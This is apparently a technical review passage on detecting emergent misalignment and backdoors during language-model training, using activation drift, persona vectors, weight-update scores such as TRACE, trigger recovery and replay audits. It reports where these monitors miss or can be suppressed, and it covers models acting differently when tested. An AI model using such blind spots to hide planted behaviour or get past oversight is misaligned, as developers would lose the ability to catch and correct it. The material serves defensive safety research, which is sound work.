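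The low false alarm rate also depends on the regressor. The variant mentioned earlier that flagged 11.6% of the safe checkpoints used gradient boosting, another method based on decision trees. A linear regressor flagged 21.1% of the safe checkpoints and missed 16.6% of the dangerous ones. On the calibration runs, the random forest had slightly higher accuracy than gradient boosting but a lower AUROC, so a developer could reasonably have chosen either.

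The main version made nine errors, all of them in timing. The published figures imply that three of the four early alarms came one checkpoint early and the other came two checkpoints early, which accounts for the five false alarms. The four late alarms each came one checkpoint late, which accounts for the four misses.

Leads this short may reflect noise in the behavioural test. If all 72 answers count, the test classes four misaligned answers (5.6%) as safe and five (6.9%) as dangerous. At a true rate of 6%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend the monitor as a low-compute way to decide when to run the behavioural test, and do not claim that it consistently gives advance warning.

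The 12 safe runs were an easy test for false alarms because they all used the number sequences, which hardly changed the models' activations. The numbers have sinister associations that were meant to cause misalignment, but in Gemma the shift was only 1.6% of the size of the original activations. The 12 runs supplied 156 of the 251 safe checkpoints. The other 95 came from dangerous runs before they turned dangerous, and the monitor flagged five of those checkpoints (5.3%).

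### How far the activations move, and in which direction

A harder test requires harmless training that moves the activations a long way. Nghiem and colleagues first examined how the activations had drifted in their calibration runs. A single axis through the seven-dimensional space explained 78.6% of the variation between the final drift vectors. Moving along this axis makes a model less harmless, less helpful and more power-seeking, at least as these directions measure those traits.

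In Llama and Gemma, nearly all runs moved along this axis, including those on school mathematics, so harmless training can also shift a model towards "less harmless". In these two models, the distance moved distinguished mathematics from bad medical advice, but the direction did not. In Mistral and Qwen, the harmless runs moved less far and in a somewhat different direction.

Distance along the axis can also be a poor guide to how often a model gives misaligned answers. Two Llama runs moved almost equally far along it, but the one trained on insecure code ended with 4.0% misaligned answers and the one trained on subtly wrong advice with 29.2%. The runs moved differently along the seven separate directions, and the regressor can use that difference.

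The extreme-sports runs test this by training models on either dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions. GPT-4o wrote the harmless answers. Each of the four models had three runs with each type of answer. The table gives approximate averages at the final checkpoint, with the length of the drift vector as a fraction of the original activation size.

| Model | Training | Drift | Misaligned answers | Monitor's estimate |
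|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Dangerous | 0.57 | 22.2% | 16.3% |
| Llama | Harmless | 0.41 | 0.0% | 3.4% |
| Gemma | Dangerous | 0.39 | 21.7% | 16.3% |
| Gemma | Harmless | 0.12 | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Qwen | Dangerous | 0.28 | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Qwen | Harmless | 0.18 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Mistral | Dangerous | 0.23 | 26.4% | 14.7% |
| Mistral | Harmless | 0.08 | 0.0% | 4.3% |

Harmless training shifted Llama's activations further than dangerous training shifted those of any of the other three models, so no single limit on drift could separate harmless from dangerous runs in all four. The monitor also uses the pattern across the seven directions, and its estimate for Llama's harmless runs was only 21% of its estimate for Llama's dangerous runs.

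Even so, within every model, the dangerous runs shifted activations further than the harmless ones. A separate size limit for each model could have told them apart, if the developer had known where to set it. The experiment shows that a size limit is unreliable when the calibration data include no harmless run that shifts activations this far. It does not show that size is useless or that direction alone would be enough.

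At the final checkpoint, the monitor flagged 10 of the 12 dangerous runs and none of the 12 harmless ones. Across all checkpoints, it missed 6 of the 96 dangerous ones and flagged 2 of the 216 safe ones. All six misses had true rates between 6.1% and 8.3%, close to the threshold. Four of the misses were among Qwen's eight dangerous checkpoints.

### When training differs from the calibration runs

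Nghiem and colleagues also tested the unmodified monitor under changed conditions, then tried to repair it. The table gives the share of dangerous checkpoints missed, with the false alarm rate per checkpoint in brackets.

| New condition | Original monitor | After repair | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 21.7% (0.0%) | 8.9% (2.6%) | Lower the alarm threshold to 3.5% |
| Qwen model with 14 billion weights | 100% (0.0%) | 16.4% (0.0%) | Refit on that model's own labelled runs |
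| Phi-4 model with 14 billion weights | 0.0% (7.4%) | 0.0% (5.9%) | Refit on that model's own labelled runs |
| No harmful advice or reckless sports in calibration | 68.0% (0.0%) | 7.6% (5.3%) | Add the reckless sports data |
| Model already misaligned at the start | 100% (0.0%) | 21% (10%) | Recalibrate, and count only rates above 22% as dangerous |

The researchers chose the new threshold for full fine-tuning using the test labels, so 8.9% is better than a developer could expect without those labels. The number sequences were harmless under LoRA, but full fine-tuning on them gave Llama an average misalignment rate of 9.3%, and the monitor missed 23 dangerous checkpoints in those runs.

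The results for the two larger models show that it is hard to predict whether a monitor will transfer. Monitors calibrated on the four smaller models worked on Phi-4, even though it belongs to a different family from all of them. On the larger Qwen, the random forest missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints, even though a smaller Qwen was among the four. A linear regressor, which is a simpler method, transferred better, missing 34.5% of them.

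Withholding data caused failures partly because a random forest averages rates it has seen, so it can never predict a rate above the highest in its calibration data. Without the harmful-advice and reckless-sports data, the calibration runs for the smaller Qwen and Gemma contained no checkpoint with a rate above 6%, so their monitors could not have raised any alarm. Mistral still had 65 dangerous checkpoints, from code and harmful requests, and its monitor missed only 1.9%.

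This also limits what the main test shows. In Qwen and Gemma, every dangerous calibration checkpoint came from training on bad medical advice. The dangerous test datasets contained financial and professional advice, some of it medical, so they tested the monitor on new datasets but not on a new kind of harm.

The monitor failed at every threshold tried when the model started out misaligned, probably because the drift vector measures movement since the start of the run, and a model that begins misaligned and stays that way hardly drifts. With the danger threshold at 10%, the recalibrated monitor flagged every safe checkpoint. It separated safe from dangerous checkpoints reasonably well only when the researchers raised the danger threshold to 22%, which would ignore most of the misalignment that the original monitor was meant to catch.

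Longer training needed a different fix. In runs of 626 steps on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, the models stayed below 6% misalignment but kept drifting, and a monitor based only on distance along the main axis flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. The researchers added a long harmless run to the calibration data and gave the regressor the step number as well as the distance. This version caught every dangerous checkpoint in equally long runs on financial advice, with a false alarm rate of at most 2.8% in any model. Using all seven directions with the step number was less reliable, and a linear version flagged 95% of Llama's harmless checkpoints. The new monitor was also sensitive to its alarm threshold, which was an estimated probability of 50%. Raising the threshold to 60% would have missed 26% of Llama's dangerous checkpoints, and lowering it to 40% would have flagged 25% of Qwen's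 harmless ones.

Even rewording the system prompts that define the traits raised the share of missed checkpoints in the main test from 1.8% to 8.8%, although the AUROC hardly changed. A developer who changes the model, the training method or the prompts needs new labelled runs to set the threshold, including some in which the model becomes dangerous.

### Persona vectors and related signals

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a single trait, such as evil or sycophancy. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers extract one. They prompt the model to show the trait and then to suppress it, and discard answers that are incoherent or fail to do what the prompt asked. They then subtract the average activations of the answers that suppress the trait from those of the answers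 that show it. Adding the vector to the activations during use strengthens the trait, so the direction affects behaviour.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) suggests why a narrow dataset might move a model along such a direction. Fine-tuning can in effect add a constant vector to the activations, and a vector along an existing "evil" direction can fit insecure code more efficiently than learning to write insecure code specifically. Because the vector is constant, it also appears on unrelated prompts, and the trait-space monitor relies on this.

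On its own, the evil vector was sensitive but raised too many false alarms, as the table for the main test shows. A random forest reduced its false alarms to 8.4% but increased its misses to 14.7%.

Using fixed directions would be riskier in pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors at 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion weights. The vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and the early ones could steer the finished model. But the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. A monitor that kept an early direction throughout pretraining could therefore report a change in a trait when only the model's representation of it had changed.

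*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives causal evidence that persona directions are worth monitoring. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, removing a few of these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. The intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow task.

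Nadaf's attempt at a very early forecast shows how hard it is to set an absolute threshold. Nadaf compared the first training step with the weight change that most increases the model's preference for misaligned answers. Insecure code moved the weights slightly more in that direction than the same code presented as teaching material. Ordinary chat data moved them further still, with a cosine of 0.023 against 0.019 for insecure code, so a threshold low enough to catch the insecure code would also have flagged the chat data.

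In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for a more specific signal in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One of the 2.1 million features, which they call "toxic persona", responds strongly to speech by morally questionable characters. This feature became more active after fine-tuning on data with only 5% incorrect answers, when the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment appeared at 25% incorrect answers for health advice and 75% for code.

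The researchers suggest that such features could serve as an early-warning system. But this experiment compared finished models trained on different data mixtures. It showed that the feature appeared at lower doses of the harmful data than misalignment did, but not that it appeared earlier in training. When results are scored by run, an alarm on a model that ends at 0% misalignment is a false alarm unless the behavioural test missed something. The researchers had also selected the feature for its effect on misalignment they already knew about. In the main trait-space test, a much smaller autoencoder with 256 features missed at least 31.8% of the dangerous checkpoints.

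Narrow datasets may make all these signals look stronger than they would be in ordinary training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models' activations on the first few tokens of unrelated web text before and after narrow fine-tuning. An AI agent given the differences and allowed to send the models five prompts identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. An agent without the differences did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

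The traces faded when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the data. In tests on models taught false facts, the agents generally failed once half the examples were ordinary text. Some models also learned the false facts less well, so dilution weakened the planted change as well as its trace. Broad chat training left little or no detectable trace. These results concern identifying the subject of training, not detecting misalignment, but they are a reason to repeat the trait-space test with diluted harmful data.

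### A clustering signal with very few runs behind it

In *Feature Lottery?*, Yang (2026) proposes a signal that needs neither named traits nor labelled runs. The method fits a simple clustering model to a network's activations, treating them as several round clouds of equal width. Let β be 1 divided by the square of that width, and let λ be the variance of the activations in the direction where they vary most. In theory, the best fit places all the clouds at the same centre until β exceeds a critical value, β_c = 1/λ, above which moving them apart improves the fit. Yang takes this crossing as the moment when concepts can start to emerge. If λ is 4, for example, β crosses the critical value when the width of the clouds falls below 2.

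In one test, Yang trained an image network without labels and changed one training setting per run. One change reduced the final accuracy of the network's clusters from about 55% to 25%. In that run, the ratio β/β_c diverged from the healthy run's at epoch 2, and accuracy diverged at epoch 10. With a smaller batch size, the ratio diverged just as early, but final accuracy was higher, at about 70%. The ratio therefore responded to an improvement as well as to damage. Yang used one seed per condition and chose the thresholds after seeing the curves, so the eight-epoch lead has no measured false alarm rate.

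In another test, altered runs branched from one healthy checkpoint, as in a shared-prefix fork. Removing a stabilising part of the training method changed the ratio sharply within a single batch. This test also used one seed per condition.

The grokking runs had more seeds and gave clearer results. In all 15 runs of a small transformer, the ratio crossed its critical value within 34 to 60 steps, thousands of steps before most of the runs grokked. Three of the runs, trained without weight decay, had still not grokked after 50,000 steps. As an alarm for grokking, the crossing would come well in advance, but it would have been a false alarm in all three of those runs. Yang's forecast of whether and when a network groks also requires the weight decay setting, which is known before training starts.

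The method has a further problem with language models. In the layer of Pythia-160M that Yang examined, the activations vary about 380 times as much in one direction as in the average direction. A clustering model attached directly to them starts above the critical value, so there is no crossing to observe.

### Hidden backdoors and changes of reward

Nghiem and colleagues did not test hidden backdoors, and their monitor is poorly suited to finding them. The 115 prompts contain no trigger, so the average activation can reveal a backdoor only through its side effects on ordinary inputs. Even if one prompt contained the trigger, its shift would count for only 1/115 of the average. Reading activations instead of answers may help with a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, but the researchers have not shown that it does.

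Nghiem and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, in which the harmful answers are part of the training data. A change of reward can also cause emergent misalignment. The OpenAI researchers produced it in o3-mini, a reasoning model, by rewarding incorrect answers in reinforcement learning. Nghiem and colleagues leave open whether activations would move along the same axis in that case.

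## Traces of planted training in the weights

Unlike the trait-space monitor, a monitor that reads the weights needs no prompts. If someone has planted a backdoor, some weights must differ from what clean training would have produced, even if nobody ever types the trigger. It is hard to recognise that difference among all the other changes training makes.

A weight update is the difference between two checkpoints, ΔW = W(later) − W(earlier). The checkpoints can be one training step apart or come from before and after a whole fine-tune. For LoRA, the update is the trained correction, so researchers can compare it directly with an update from full fine-tuning.

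### Why the size of an update says little

The size of an update, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, grows with the number of steps and the learning rate, whatever the data. In one experiment in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, researchers trained models to comply with harmful requests, to refuse them, or to give ordinary helpful answers. The updates grew substantially between steps 10 and 200 in all three cases.

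The size of the weight update can still help identify harmful training if the models were otherwise trained identically and the share of harmful data is high. In the same study, size separated models trained on purely harmful data from models trained on harmless data with an AUROC of 0.96. The AUROC fell to 0.67 with 10% harmful data and 0.50 with 1%. For backdoors, size could be misleading. When half the training examples carried the backdoor, the AUROC was 0.125, which means the clean model usually had the larger update.

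To look for planted training, researchers compare an unknown weight update with updates from known runs of the same starting model. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) trains a classifier on LoRA adapters known to be clean or backdoored, and reports 100% accuracy on held-out adapters in three model families. Such results may not hold for larger models. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, the AUROC of another weights-only detector fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at 7 billion.

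### How TRACE scores an update

*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace* introduced TRACE in October 2026. The method needs three groups of reference runs, all starting from the same model. The first group trains on answers that comply with harmful requests, the second on refusals of harmful requests, and the third on ordinary chat, mathematics and code. Each group's average update is its prototype. The first group's prototype is the harmful prototype, μ_C, and the average of the other two is the non-harmful prototype, μ_N.

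For an unknown update, TRACE finds the coefficients γ_C and γ_N that bring γ_C·μ_C + γ_N·μ_N as close to the update as possible, with neither coefficient below zero. The score is

s = γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N),

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A score near 1 means that the update resembles harmful training much more than harmless training.

Suppose a model has only three weights, with μ_C = (4, 0, 0) and μ_N = (0, 2, 0). For the update (2, 3, 0), the best coefficients are 0.5 and 1.5, so the score is 0.25. The score does not depend on the update's size, since doubling the update to (4, 6, 0) doubles both coefficients and leaves the score at 0.25. The score also does not reflect any part of an update that resembles neither of the two known kinds of training. The update (2, 3, 10) still scores 0.25, even though most of it lies in a direction that neither prototype covers.

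The researchers tested the score on the ladder of doses described earlier, which gave 760 finished checkpoints from four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Within each model, the rank correlation between the share of harmful examples and the score was between 0.986 and 0.992. In Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion weights, it was 0.994 and 0.960, respectively.

Even with a high correlation over the whole range from 0% to 100% harmful data, detection could fail at low percentages. The AUROC for distinguishing models trained on some harmful data from models trained only on harmless data was 0.72 at 1% harmful data, 0.84 at 2%, 0.995 at 5% and 1.00 from 10% upwards. These runs had only 100 training examples, so 1% means a single harmful example, repeated about 16 times during training.

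The paired runs, which used identical prompts but different target answers, are the strongest evidence that TRACE detects more than an unusual topic. As the share of harmful prompts rose, the score rose in runs where the target answers complied, but stayed much lower and generally fell in runs where they refused. The AUROC for telling the two kinds of run apart was 0.84 when 1% of prompts were harmful and 0.96 when 2% were.

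The signal also persisted when the researchers fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on a larger dataset of 10,000 varied instruction examples, at most 10% of them harmful. They kept the old references, and the rank correlations were 0.979 and 0.992. By contrast, the activation traces that Minder and colleagues studied faded when they mixed in ordinary text.

Changing the learning rate, the number of steps or the LoRA settings shifted the scores but barely changed their order, so an alarm threshold set on one training recipe might fail on another.

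The researchers also used TRACE to score successive checkpoints from 60 runs, at steps 10, 25, 50, 100 and 200, with five runs for each combination of model and type of training. Harmful training consistently gave higher scores. Scores stayed flat or fell in six of the eight combinations with harmless training. They rose modestly in the other two, refusal training in Mistral and ordinary training in Qwen, so an alarm triggered by any rise would sometimes be false.

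At the same checkpoints, the researchers measured how often jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals) produced harmful answers. The score and this rate tended to rise and fall together in 46 of the 60 runs, and the median rank correlation within a run was 0.52. Adjusted for the type and stage of training, the correlation was 0.52 in Llama, about 0.3 in Qwen and OLMo, and −0.18 in Mistral. The score therefore identifies the kind of training better than it measures how harmful the model has become by a given step. None of the runs switched objective partway, so the test doesn't show how much warning the score would give of an objective change.

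### A backdoor that the references did not cover

The researchers also tested TRACE on planted training that differed from the references, using the backdoor described earlier, in which a made-up word triggers toxic answers. Poison rates ranged from 1% to 50%. At 50%, the attack success rate was at least 99.7%, and at most 0.5% of answers to clean prompts were toxic. At 1%, the backdoor mostly failed to form.

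With the original references, the AUROC across all poison rates was 0.232, which is worse than chance, because backdoored models tended to score as less harmful than clean ones. At poison rates of 25% and 50%, the AUROC was zero, so within each model, every backdoored run scored below every clean run. A developer could not simply reverse the score, because harmless training should also produce a low score.

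The researchers then added a backdoor prototype for each model, the average update from 24 backdoored runs, and counted its coefficient as harmful. The table gives the AUROC at each poison rate, averaged over the four models.

| Poison rate | Original references | With backdoor references |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.250 | 0.625 |
| 2% | 0.250 | 0.625 |
| 5% | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| 10% | 0.062 | 0.625 |
| 25% | 0.000 | 0.688 |
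| 50% | 0.000 | 0.692 |

The average AUROC rose to 0.721, but it varied widely between models. It was 0.990 in Qwen, 0.719 in Llama, 0.615 in Mistral and 0.563 in OLMo. These figures are imprecise because there were only five clean control runs per model.

The new references came from the same backdoor dataset as the test runs, with the same trigger and different seeds. A developer who could build such references would already know the backdoor. The method also needed many of them. With eight backdoored references instead of 24, the AUROC was only about 0.35. The extra prototype slightly weakened the original test for harmful training, lowering its AUROC from 0.9998 to 0.954 on new data that the researchers had assembled by hand.

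### Recovering a trigger from a finished model

The trigger-recovery method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, from November 2026, needs no backdoored references. It assumes that a model that has learned to react to a particular token must have changed unusually strongly in the matrices that process that token early in the network. The method looks for such a token as follows:

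1. Run the trusted starting model on every token in the vocabulary, after a few neutral sentence openings, and record the average input x that each token produces at each layer.
2. Take the difference ΔW between the suspect model and a clean fine-tune, and compute the length of ΔW·x for every token. A large value means that fine-tuning strongly changed how the layer responds to that token.
3. Compute the same values for pairs of clean fine-tunes. For each token, subtract the clean average from the suspect's value and divide by the clean standard deviation.
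4. Take each token's highest standardised value across the early layers. Return the highest-scoring token that consists of at least three letters.

The third step is essential because fine-tuning the same starting model tends to amplify the same tokens, whatever the data. Across all tokens, the unstandardised values from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a rank correlation of 0.78. On three backdoored models, the standardised values identified the trigger every time and the unstandardised values never did.

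The backdoors made models agree with a user's wrong answer to a question about capital cities. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. The training data also paired honest answers with decoy phrases that shared a word with the trigger, so the method could not succeed just by finding an unusual prefix. With its rules fixed in advance, it returned a piece of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2 (360 million weights) and six in GPT-2-medium (355 million).

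The highest standardised value can also serve as an alarm for whether a backdoor exists. In a test with a changed learning rate, this alarm flagged two of six clean models before rescaling. After rescaling, it flagged none of them and still flagged every backdoored model. Rescaling helped because the new learning rate had changed the size of the update without planting anything. Six clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, even for this one recipe.

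The backdoor's training leaves this signal, but the signal may not be what makes the backdoor work. When the experimenter reset every scanned weight to its original value, the attack success rate was still 97%. The method also still returned the trigger from a Qwen model that had lost its backdoor, so a monitor based on this signal could keep raising an alarm after the backdoor is gone. Someone who knows the statistic can also suppress it. The counted results cover one synthetic task in models with fewer than 0.4 billion weights, with the trigger on 12.5% of the training examples.

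### Using the weights to choose what to monitor

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use a weight update to decide which activations to monitor in the finished model. Singular value decomposition splits the update into parts that each add to the output in one direction, and ranks them by strength. They take the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices per layer. As the model processes ordinary conversations, they record the range of cosine similarities between its activations and each direction. An input whose similarity to any direction falls outside the recorded range raises an alarm, and the range then widens to include that value.

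The false alarm rate per input should fall as the ranges widen. After n − 1 harmless inputs, the chance that the next one sets a new maximum or minimum for a given direction is at most about 2/n, so with t directions the false alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. For a 32-layer model, which has 1,280 directions, this bound drops below 1% after about 256,000 inputs. In the backdoor experiments, the measured rate was below 1% on both ordinary conversations and a standard benchmark.

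The method flagged at least 93% of triggered prompts in eight of nine groups of backdoored models. The exception was a LoRA model, where it flagged only 27%, or 67% if it also monitored the model's answers. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the low rate to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations and had already widened the ranges. The method did much better with other trigger words.

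Five of the models got their backdoors from reinforcement learning on poisoned human preferences. The method flagged 99.7% of triggered prompts in these models, which is rare evidence that such training also leaves a usable trace in the weights.

But an alarm requires an input that contains the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan looked for unknown behaviours by reading the conversations at the extremes of each range, so they could find only behaviours that occurred in those conversations. The directions were also weak evidence about a model as a whole. The TRACE researchers adapted them to score whole checkpoints and got an AUROC of 0.456 on backdoors, although they had to use different matrices.

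### Re-running part of the training

All the methods so far use signature detection, in which researchers decide what mark dangerous training should leave and then search for it. In replay, an auditor instead re-runs part of the training from a saved checkpoint, following the declared recipe, and compares the results. Replay needs no assumption about what a backdoor looks like, because it flags any unexplained difference.

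Suppose the declared data change the weights by b over a segment of training, and secret tampering changes them by a further p. The weights in the original run change by b + p, plus some random variation, and those in an honest replay change by b, plus their own variation. Subtracting the replay's change from the original's removes b. If induction heads form during the segment, they form in both runs, so this harmless transition mostly cancels out. It may not cancel completely, because random variation can make it happen slightly earlier in one run.

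Replaying the declared training recipe can show that someone departed from it, but not that the recipe itself is safe. If the declared dataset already contains poisoned documents, for example because the developer unknowingly collected them from the web, both the original run and the replay learn the backdoor, and it cancels out when the two are compared. The same is true of emergent misalignment caused by data or rewards that the developer chose.

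Replay requires the starting checkpoint, the optimiser state, the exact data and settings, and enough compute to repeat the segment. It also needs a tolerance, because honest runs differ slightly. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes fine-tuning runs that shared a starting model and a seed but ended with different weights, because the chips' calculations are not exactly repeatable. In *SciCheck* (2026), the verifier first re-runs segments of their own honest run and sets the tolerance above the largest error. The error is the distance between the two sets of final weights divided by the size of the replayed update, so that large updates don't look suspicious just because of their size.

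*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) considers a client who pays a cloud provider to train a model and fears the provider might add a backdoor. In the paper's method, RTTD, the client sends the same checkpoint and the same short segment of training to several providers and measures the distance between every pair of returned models. Models from honest providers should be close to one another, while models from providers that plant different backdoors should be far from the honest providers' models and from each other. The client finds the tightest cluster of distances and tests whether a given provider's distances to the others fit it.

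In effect, each experiment was a shared-prefix fork with eight honest and eight altered branches. Over 15 experiments, the method classified 239 of 240 branches correctly (99.6%), though branches from the same experiment are not independent. It identified all 120 altered branches and raised one false alarm among the 120 honest ones, early in training, when honest runs vary more. When the starting checkpoint already contained a backdoor, the method did not attribute the backdoor to honest providers.

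These experiments used image classifiers. In a smaller language test, the method also classified all five branches of a fine-tuned BERT text classifier correctly. The method measures the distance between models by comparing how they respond when parts of an input are hidden, which works only for classifiers. Jia and colleagues knew of no suitable equivalent for models that generate text. Distances between raw weights were less reliable, because at learning rates below 0.01 two honest models could be as far apart as an honest model and a backdoored one. Raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 spread the honest models so far apart that the method could no longer find their cluster.

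RTTD needs about six honest providers and assumes that dishonest ones do not cooperate with each other. If the client checks a fraction c of the run with n providers, the extra training amounts to c(n − 1) times the original run. Checking a tenth of a run with 16 providers therefore adds 1.5 times the original training. If the tampering affects a single step, that check has a one in ten chance of covering it.

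*PoTS* (Proof-of-Training-Steps) takes less compute because the auditor repeats one training step at a time and updates only the last layers. The auditor starts from the previous checkpoint, trains those layers on the declared batch and compares the resulting weights with those the trainer reports. Freezing the earlier layers has little effect over a single step because the gradient in the last layers depends on the weights before the step. Over several steps, the frozen layers differ more and more from the trainer's, so errors accumulate and detection gets worse.

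The researchers tested this on full fine-tuning of Llama, Falcon and Qwen models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. They divided the distance between the auditor's weights and a dishonest trainer's weights by the same distance for an honest trainer, so a ratio near 1 means the auditor can't detect the tampering. When the auditor repeated only the final layer, which turns activations into token predictions, the ratio rose visibly once 10% of each batch was poisoned in every model except Llama. In Llama it rose only at 50%, although a backdoor that caused refusals already succeeded 88% of the time at 25%. Repeating a few more layers made lower poison rates detectable in Llama too.

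A check ran up to three times as fast as the training step it repeated. Unlike a monitor based on jumps in the loss, the method doesn't flag harmless jumps, because the auditor's step reproduces them. It requires identical hardware, and it works poorly with LoRA because LoRA normally leaves the final layer unchanged. The reported ratios show how far tampering stands out, but they don't give a false alarm rate at a fixed threshold.

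### Which tests covered a run in progress

| Method | What the researchers tested | Planted change |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE, harmful training | Five successive checkpoints in each of 60 fine-tuning runs | Harmful data from the first step |
| TRACE, backdoors | Finished fine-tunes | Backdoor data from the first step |
| Trigger recovery | Finished fine-tunes | Backdoor data from the first step |
| Zhong and Raghunathan | Inputs to finished fine-tunes | Several kinds of backdoor |
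| Jia and colleagues | Short segments from several stages of training | Backdoors added within the segment |
| *PoTS* | Single steps of fine-tuning | Poisoned batches, and up to three hidden steps |

A developer could compute any of these weight statistics at every checkpoint, but the backdoor results come from finished models, so they do not show when an alarm would have come. The trigger-recovery signal might appear before the backdoor works, at the same time or much later. With replay, the delay depends on how often the auditor checks. An auditor who uses PoTS at every step can raise an alarm before the next step begins, possibly long before the model has seen enough poison to acquire a backdoor, but one who checks one step in a hundred has a 1% chance of covering any particular tampered step.

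## Benign transitions and false alarms in ordinary runs

When an auditor replays part of a run, a harmless change happens in both copies and mostly cancels out when the two are compared. A monitor that follows a single run has no second copy for comparison, so it needs a threshold that dangerous changes exceed and harmless ones do not. But a large run contains many harmless changes, and some shift the monitor's measurements much more than a backdoor would.

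### What changes in a healthy run

Some of these changes come from learning itself. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues studied 50 pretraining runs of small language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. Each run lasted 143,000 steps. At every size, the models began scoring above chance on test questions around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, roughly when induction heads form. Earlier work on the same model family found other circuits appearing up to about step 5,000.

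The geometry of the activations changes too. Let pᵢ be the share of the activations' variance that lies along direction i. The effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), which equals k when the variance is spread evenly over k directions. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked the effective rank during the pretraining of Pythia and OLMo models with up to 12 billion weights. The loss fell almost steadily throughout, but the effective rank collapsed in the first steps, grew two- to threefold while the models memorised short word sequences, and fell again as they learned to use longer passages.

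A toy model with fewer dimensions than tokens went through the same phases. It first learned to separate the common tokens, and its activations spread out as it became more confident about them. The rare tokens then had to share the existing directions, and the strongest directions grew fastest, so the variance became concentrated again. This last phase disappeared when all tokens were equally common.

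The training schedule causes other changes. Most runs begin with a warm-up, in which the learning rate climbs to its peak. In the PolyPythias runs, the models' representation of features such as parts of speech changed fastest around step 2,000, when the warm-up ended. Late in a run, engineers lower the learning rate, often while making other changes. The loss curve in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) drops sharply at that point, which the developers attribute to a simultaneous switch to better data. In *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil model, a similar drop coincided with a lower learning rate, a new data mix and a longer context, so the curve cannot show how much each contributed.

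*K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's report on six language models with 0.9 to 375 billion weights, documents a large jump in loss after a change of data. At step 210,000, the team switched the largest model to a new data mix, discarded the optimiser's state and warmed up the learning rate again. The loss averaged 0.88 over the last 2,000 steps before the switch and 1.10 over the first 100 steps after it. This rise of 0.22 is about 28 times the fall of 0.008 nats in the earlier example of a backdoor in 0.1% of the data. After 50,000 steps on the new mix, the loss was still 1.01.

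A monitor with a fixed threshold can raise false alarms after such a jump. The K2 Team's loss monitor sends a notification when five consecutive losses all exceed 0.95 and the largest exceeds 0.99. Losses like those at the start of the new phase would trigger it almost constantly, and the team warns that engineers must reset the thresholds whenever the range of the loss shifts.

Training data can also cause smaller changes in the loss. The loss curve in *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) has visible steps where the data mix changes. It also has 16 faint dips in each phase, because duplicate texts sat at roughly the same place in each of 16 data files. According to *InfiX-V1* (2026), changing the mix gradually reduces loss spikes. However, a gradual change gives a monitor no single point in the run at which to expect a disturbance.

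Later stages often lengthen the context, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and they can change behaviour as well as loss. In *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the average score on more than 50 tests rose when a stage of higher-quality data began and dipped slightly during context extension. In *How2Everything* (2026), OLMo 2 7B's score on writing how-to instructions rose from 8.8 to 10.4 over the last 186,000 steps of pretraining, then to 22.3 after midtraining, a further stage on selected data. A monitor that flags any abrupt change in ability would flag the second rise, even though the developers wanted it.

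Starting reinforcement learning can reverse a signal's direction. Li and colleagues found that the effective rank of Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-weight model, rose steadily during supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences, then fell steadily once training switched to rewards for verifiably correct answers. The model's output also became less varied. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved more mathematics problems than before when allowed 16 attempts at each, but fewer when allowed 256.

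Loss spikes are the most frequent disturbance. The K2 Team counted a spike whenever the loss rose more than five typical deviations above its recent median. When a spike or other fault did serious harm, the engineers returned to an earlier checkpoint and discarded the training after it. In the table, a rollback is any return of more than 250 steps, whatever its cause.

| Model (weights) | Spikes in the run they kept | Spikes on discarded branches | Rollbacks |
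|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 65 | 2 | 3 |
| 3.7 billion | 225 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 billion | 403 | 106 | 43 |
| 32 billion | 100 | 5 | 13 |
| 36 billion | 30 | 3 | 5 |
| 375 billion, first data mix | 83 | 184 | 29 |
| 375 billion, second data mix | 71 | 38 | 11 |

An alarm at every spike would have gone off at least 30 times in each run. The size of the gradient helped predict a spike only in the last ten steps before it. Other training recipes produce far fewer spikes. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports only one in its whole run.

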